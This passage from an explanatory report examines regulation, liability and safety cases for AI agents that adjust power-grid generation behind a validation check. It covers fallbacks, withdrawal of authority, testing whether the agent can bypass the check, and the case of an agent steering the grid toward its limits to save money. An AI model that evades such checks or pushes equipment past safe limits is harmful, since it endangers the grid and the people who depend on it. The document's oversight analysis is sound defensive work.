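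Human oversight is a design requirement. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state. Stopping a correction to an overloaded line may itself be unsafe, so a provider would have to include a fallback to meet the rule's purpose.

The Act requires two people to confirm a result from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but it does not require a person to approve each infrastructure action. This may be sensible, because two human approvals for every five-minute dispatch would be unworkable, but an automatic check would not have that drawback.

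A utility that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to competent people, ensure that the input data it controls is relevant, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A failure that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure must be reported to the authorities within two days.

The utility can also become the provider. If it gives a general-purpose language model a high-risk purpose, such as deciding which protective actions to release, the provider's duties pass to the utility. These include risk management and testing, even though the utility probably cannot inspect the model's inner workings.

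### British guidance and the nine-agency principles

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It recommends governance, risk assessment and staff skills in proportion to the risk, so that AI is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance adds no requirements. Existing licence conditions and laws on electrical safety and cybersecurity still apply, whether a person or an AI system made the decision. Yu's 2026 review calls for clear governance as autonomy increases, which suggests that the current arrangement may not be enough for long.

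In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), issued more specific principles for AI in operational technology. They concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because the models can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information.

The agencies define safety as functional safety, meaning protection from physical harm. Their advice would clearly rule out a language model in a turbine's overspeed trip. It is less clear whether it rules out a model that moves 60 MW between power stations, because that is a routine economic decision on most days but a safety decision when a line is close to tripping. The agencies are less strict about active control in general, and advise operators to limit it when no human is in the loop.

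The agencies' advice on human oversight depends on whether an AI system only makes recommendations or controls equipment directly. Recommendations can go through the utility's existing process for approving changes. When a system controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. If AI is actively updating control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the equipment's state to trigger human intervention. The sensors could provide independent evidence, as smart meters did in Xia's check. The agencies also want staff to practise checking AI output with other instruments and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

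Their advice on fallbacks is more concrete than the AI Act's. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the switch. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. Contracts should let the operator, rather than the vendor, turn AI features off. Logs should identify the AI system separately from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell who or what issued a command.

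The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the operational network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. An AI system that only advises operators can work this way, but one that controls equipment needs a return path, and the principles contain no detailed method for testing each command on that path against a model of the grid. Their disclaimer states that they are voluntary, so ignoring them does not itself break any rule. A court might still treat them as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

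### Who is liable for an approved action

An AI system's proposal could push the grid over a limit even after a validation layer and an operator have approved it. Mondaq describes it as an open question whether a company faces the same enforcement when an AI decision causes a reliability violation as when a human decision does. TOP-001 gives little support for treating the two differently, because it places its duties on the company and makes no exception for decisions by software. NERC cannot enforce those duties against an AI vendor that is not itself a registered grid company.

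However, the law encourages quick recovery more strongly than checking beforehand, so the bad approval might not be a violation. For an ordinary limit, TOP-001 penalises failing to start the plan for correcting the problem. For a limit whose breach could cause a wide-area failure, it penalises staying over the limit for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes. An unsafe approval that operators reversed within ten minutes might therefore break neither rule, while one left in place for 40 minutes would break the second.

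Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In setting them, NERC considers the company's record, whether it reported the violation itself, whether it cooperated, whether it had a compliance programme, and whether managers were involved in an intentional violation or tried to conceal one. Logs from a validation layer could help a utility show that it took care, but they would also show every time somebody overrode a refusal.

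Lawsuits over damage are less predictable. Mondaq lists three possible theories of liability: product liability for a vendor's defective algorithm, negligence by a generating company that failed to oversee or test the system, and strict liability if AI controls an abnormally dangerous activity. In the three-bus example, the vendor would argue that its software worked correctly and that the utility supplied a wrong rating for line 1-3. The injured party would reply that the utility should have verified the rating. If most utilities ran independent checks, a utility that didn't would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

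Even customers with a strong case might recover little, because utility tariffs in many US states limit compensation for power cuts unless the utility was grossly negligent. Insurance may not help either, since standard policies may exclude losses related to AI or cyber incidents, according to Mondaq.

In the EU, a provider or utility that breaches the high-risk duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act does not cover compensation. A separate directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury to people and damage to their property, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a utility could not use it to recover the cost of a burnt-out transformer and would depend on its contract with the vendor.

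The table compares the main duties with the five places for a check. The last column gives the party that would probably face enforcement in the United States if an approved AI action led to a violation.

| Place of the check | Closest existing duty | Gap | Probably liable in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | NERC: procedure for data quality and a documented method for ratings. AI Act: relevant input data | No duty to verify the readings and records behind each action | Transmission operator, or the line's owner for a wrong rating |
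| Predicted consequence | NERC: study of the next day's plan and an assessment every 30 minutes. EU grid rules: joint assessment of actions that affect neighbours | No general duty to test each action on the day | Transmission operator |
| Permission | NERC: certified operators and access controls. AI Act: ability to override and stop the system | No minimum time for review and no expiry of approvals | The operator's employer |
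| Equipment | NERC: recipients may refuse instructions that violate safety or equipment requirements | Unclear for commands that software sends by itself | The generator's operator, if it ignores a duty of its own |
| Fleet or whole system | NERC: monitoring of supply and demand, with standards on large computing loads awaiting approval. Great Britain: random delays in car chargers | TOP-001 has no category for aggregators of small devices | The company that balances the grid, with the aggregator liable mainly under contracts and market rules |

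## Safety cases for AI decisions and their checks

A utility could meet nearly all the rules above and still not know whether its validation layer is good enough to let an AI agent adjust generation. UK nuclear operators answer this kind of question with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

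A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the overspeed trip will shut off the steam in time". Evidence is something a reviewer can verify, such as the results of yearly valve tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, if engineers tested the valve at low steam pressure, they have to explain why it would also close at full pressure. They divide a large claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each of them directly.

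The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces conditions attached to every UK nuclear site licence. According to ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, one condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and two others cover how operators write and periodically review these cases. Operators must show that they have reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. The operator owns the case and remains legally responsible for it even if a contractor writes it. A case consists mostly of intentions at the design stage, but each claim needs evidence by the time the plant runs.

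UK law also requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and similar reports for large chemical sites. NERC standards and EU grid rules do not require safety cases, so a utility that wrote one for an AI agent would do so voluntarily.

### What nuclear regulators have written about AI

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper, which is neither a requirement nor official guidance, sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. If a failure would be serious but people have time to verify each output, they need a robust way to do it. If there isn't time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures. An agent that moves generation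 every five minutes would probably belong in this last group.

The regulators wrote that no method existed to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that for most AI systems testing alone could not provide significant assurance. They suggested limiting the AI's outputs with a conventional system. If every output within the limits is safe, the operator can base its safety case on the limits instead of the AI. This is also the main argument for a validation layer.

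They also warn that AI outside a protection system can increase the demands on that system, as in the overspeed example. If an AI system recommended too little maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine, the turbine could trip more often and shut down the reactor each time.

Later work has not overturned these conclusions. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises research, commissioned by ONR and published in April 2026, that found no suitable way to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences. The research also found that operators could successfully use AI in many nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology.

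The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. It is now working with French and German organisations on ways for regulators to analyse text such as event reports. An OECD project has studied AI for monitoring nuclear plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

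ONR and several nuclear companies drafted parts of mock safety cases for two uses of AI, inspecting X-rays of welds and characterising radioactive waste. Each draft made three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them. The participants found no fundamental reason why existing regulation would rule out either use. But ONR does not treat this finding as a formal position, and neither system would control a running reactor.

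### A safety case for an agent that moves generation

Suppose a utility wants an agent to adjust four generators on the two-line grid, with a consequence check between the agent and the power stations. Its top claim might be that no more than one in 1,000 released changes will put a line above its post-outage limit. The claim would apply only under these operating conditions:

1. The agent can move at most 50 MW in total away from the operator's schedule.
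2. Every line is in service, and the grid meets the N-1 rule before the change.
3. The state estimate is less than a minute old.
4. The agent, the check and the network model are the versions that the utility tested.

If any condition fails, the agent loses its authority to act. This makes the claim easier to defend but excludes storms and other disturbances, when operators might most want help.

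Four sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | What the utility has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every command passes through the check, which tests every limit that a generation change could break | The agent has no equipment credentials, attempts to bypass the check fail, and engineers have compared its limits with the operator's own list |
| Independence | No single error can mislead both the agent and the check | A list of the data, records and suppliers they share, surveys of line ratings, and separate meters on heavily loaded lines |
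| Timing | An approved change stays safe until the next dispatch cycle | Measured delays and records of how fast flows change, including during disturbances |
| Fallback | A simpler control keeps the grid within limits if the check refuses a change or fails | Monthly handovers on the live grid, and simulated handovers from states near the limits |

The coverage claim depends on the list of limits being complete. If the list omitted voltage, a DC check, which doesn't calculate voltages, would appear to cover everything. Even a full AC check would miss a relay set to trip at 85 MW on a line rated for 120 MW. Engineers could compare the list with past disturbances and add the relay settings, but they could not prove that the list is complete.

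Independence is the weakest of the four. The agent and the check both take line ratings from the network model, and a separate meter would not reveal a wrong rating because it measures only the line's flow. If the ratings are surveyed once a year, an error could affect both the agent and the check for up to 12 months. The utility should therefore state in the safety case that the ratings are a shared source of error, and keep spare capacity to allow for it.

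Establishing the timing claim requires a sufficient margin as well as a fast check. Suppose the check approves a change that leaves the northern line 5 MW below its limit, and the line's post-outage flow can rise by 3 MW a minute. The flow could pass the limit after 100 seconds. To cover the full five minutes until the next cycle, the check needs a margin of 15 MW, however quickly it runs. The main objection to estimating this margin from ordinary days' records is that they would understate it, because flows change faster and measurements arrive later in a disturbance.

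Monthly handover tests show that the fallback starts, but they all begin from a healthy grid, because no operator would overload a line for a test. Operators can therefore only test recovery from a dangerous state in simulation, which may use the same faulty network model that caused the danger.

Even if all four sub-claims hold, the top claim is weaker than it sounds. An agent that makes 12 changes an hour makes about 105,000 a year, so one unsafe change in 1,000 means about 105 a year. If operators take five minutes to correct each one, the grid is vulnerable for about nine hours a year. If the southern line fails once a year at a random time, it would fail during those hours about once in 1,000 years. But if a wrong rating kept the northern line above its true limit for one month every year, the southern line would fail during that month about once in 12 years. The utility therefore also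 needs a claim about how quickly it would find and correct an unsafe change.

### What a run of successful tests can prove

The 3/n rule extends the calculation for Rogers's five successes to any number of independent trials, n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. To support a bound of one in 1,000, the utility needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the utility needs about 4,700 trials in total. If the utility fixes the fault, it cannot count the earlier successes, because they came from a different version.

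A less demanding target needs far fewer trials. In the weld example, ONR reports a target of detecting 90% of significant defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence. A system could meet it by finding 29 defects in a row. But good manufacturing leaves few real defects to test on, so developers may have to consider synthetic data or data from other applications.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. At 12 changes an hour, an agent makes 3,000 changes in ten and a half days, probably with similar weather and few changes to the network. A common correction for grouped trials is:

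effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 288 changes a day and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 100 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Trials spread across a year's seasons and network layouts would provide much more evidence.

Simulated trials have a different weakness, which is that the simulator may not match the real grid. Suppose it misrepresents 2% of the situations that occur on the real grid, and the check fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the target, and a million successful simulations would not reveal it. Simulation is still useful for finding faults in the check, since it can include outages that nobody would deliberately cause on a live grid.

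The utility can get more realistic evidence by running the agent and the check on live data without letting any command reach a generator. After a few months, engineers would know how often data arrives late, how long the check takes during a disturbance and how many sensible proposals it refuses. When an operator happens to make a change similar to one the agent proposed, the engineers can compare the check's prediction with the measured result.

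Such a trial cannot show what the agent's other proposals would have done. It also leaves the grid in states that people chose, whereas an agent with authority might move it closer to its limits to save money. The next stage therefore must use real but small actions. ONR suggests starting with stricter controls and relaxing some of them as early operation provides evidence. The agent might first move 5 MW at a time with an operator's approval, then 5 MW without approval, and later more. Each increase needs its own evidence, or the utility could repeat Rogers's mistake.

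### When a vendor changes the model

All this evidence applies to the version the utility tested. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, describes changes that may never enter a utility's approval process. A vendor might switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier. An employee might connect an approved tool to a new data source, or a model update might alter the recommendations operators see. Under NERC's CIP-010 standard, companies compare changes with a recorded baseline of each system's configuration. The post argues that a vendor's model update can change how a tool behaves without changing that baseline.

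A new model that finds cheaper plans can also make an unchanged check less effective, because more of the model's plans will be close to a limit. If a small error in equipment ratings would make 20% of the new model's plans unsafe, compared with 2% of the old model's, the check could approve ten times as many unsafe plans.

A utility would need the vendor's contract to fix the model version and require notice of updates. It could also send the model the same 50 test cases every day and investigate if the answers changed by more than their usual variation. ONR notes that not every change needs complete revalidation, so the utility should decide beforehand which changes reopen which claims. For the agent in the example, the triggers might be:

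| Trigger | Immediate response | Evidence needed before authority returns |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or vendor feature | Agent can only advise | Repeat of the standard tests and a period on live data without authority |
| New data source or permission | Block the new connection | Review of coverage and independence |
| New line, rating or relay setting | Agent can only advise in the affected area | Consequence check tested on the updated network model |
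| Weekly refusals rise from 2% to 6% | Agent can only advise | Explanation of the increase |
| An unsafe change reaches the grid | Withdraw all authority and start the fallback | Correction of the cause and review of every claim it affects |

The fourth trigger covers drift, in which grid conditions gradually move away from those in the model's training data while the software stays the same.

### Decision records and withdrawal of authority

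To find out why the layer released a harmful change, investigators need a record of the information the agent and the check had at the time. In most systems this information is scattered across separate logs. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes one record per decision with six groups of fields: the inputs, the logic applied, the other systems involved, quality indicators, any human override, and the time. For a 50 MW move, the record could include the age of the state estimate, the versions of the agent and the network model, the predicted flow, the limit, and the name of anyone who approved the move.

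Systems that make thousands of decisions a second cannot easily keep all of this, so Solozobov, an independent researcher, recommends brief records for every decision and complete records only for high-stakes ones. An agent that makes 12 changes an hour could keep a complete record of each. The record would show what authorised a learned model's output, but not why the model produced it. Solozobov assessed the design by analysis and did not test it on a grid.

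After each change, the utility should add the measured flow to its records. Engineers could then test the check continuously, with very little extra work, by comparing every prediction with the result. The utility should also keep the records for longer than the six months the EU AI Act requires, since some of the input errors behind ERCOT's pricing faults could go unnoticed for longer.

Withdrawing authority should take a single step, such as cancelling the permission that lets the layer send the agent's commands. Returning it is harder, and CNSC, ONR and NRC advise developers to consider when and how an operator who has taken control should give it back to the AI. In the example, someone other than the person who wants the agent running again could review the evidence in the table's last column and sign the decision.

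Withdrawing the agent's authority also requires people who can still do the work. ONR and its partners noted that reliance on AI could reduce staff's skills and awareness, especially where people have to step in when the AI is unavailable. An operator who has not balanced the two lines by hand for a year may do it badly when the agent loses its authority. Regular days without the agent would keep operators in practice and test the fallback.

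### Evidence packages from SAFERai.power

EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative could give utilities a common format for much of this evidence. EPRI says the initiative's central document, the AI System Risk File, will cover a system's purpose, data sources, limitations, human oversight, test results, monitoring and incidents, and the events that require a new assessment. A separate registry will list each system's owner, permissions, level of autonomy and change triggers.

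EPRI plans to separate the vendor's evidence from the utility's, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. A vendor could show that its agent passed 3,000 trials on a standard grid, but only the utility can show that its own line ratings are correct and that the agent has no other route to the generators. Without this separation, a utility could easily mistake the vendor's test report for a safety case.

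The two-year plan includes pilot evaluations in months 7 to 12, followed by version 1.0 and templates for safety and reliability cases in months 13 to 18. If the plan started at the launch in August 2026, the templates would arrive between late 2027 and early 2028. EPRI aims to release the full toolkit in 2028. A utility that wants to give an agent authority before then will have to write its own case.

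EPRI lists NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO among the founding members, and their involvement could help the templates become standard practice. Microsoft and NVIDIA are also members, so companies that sell AI will help decide what evidence AI suppliers should provide. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year depending on their size, and EPRI says the larger fees do not buy more influence. Utilities and grid operators will still need to make sure the templates require evidence that vendors would find inconvenient.

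### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson, who worked on the missile-program experiment, argue that such cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who write a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then collect support for it. Their employer has usually already paid for the system, and reviewers may see only the finished argument.

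The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that many of those who worked on its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they missed serious fire hazards. ONR's guide has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod case.

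Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case has to include the evidence against it. ONR expects operators to identify optimism, uncertainty and weaknesses, and to explain what they are doing about any significant problems. A written argument also gives an outside reviewer specific claims to challenge. In the worked example, a reviewer who read the independence claim would soon ask where the line ratings came from. A utility that only followed a checklist could be just as biased, and its reasoning would be harder to examine.

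These replies justify the method better than they justify how companies often use it. In June 2026, ONR replaced two of its guides with one shorter set of expectations. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the regulator wants safety cases to go back to being practical documents that operators use, rather than ones written mainly to satisfy a regulatory process, which suggests that many had become paperwork. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

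Language models could make the problem worse, because they can write a fluent argument for almost any claim. ONR expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to draft a case, build its arguments or do its analysis. EPRI's toolkit is also meant to help draft documentation, though people will keep authority over important decisions.

The most practical remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the check will approve a harmful change, and to give that team enough time and access to look for one. Rafy's check seemed perfect until Rafy deliberately gave it wrong data.
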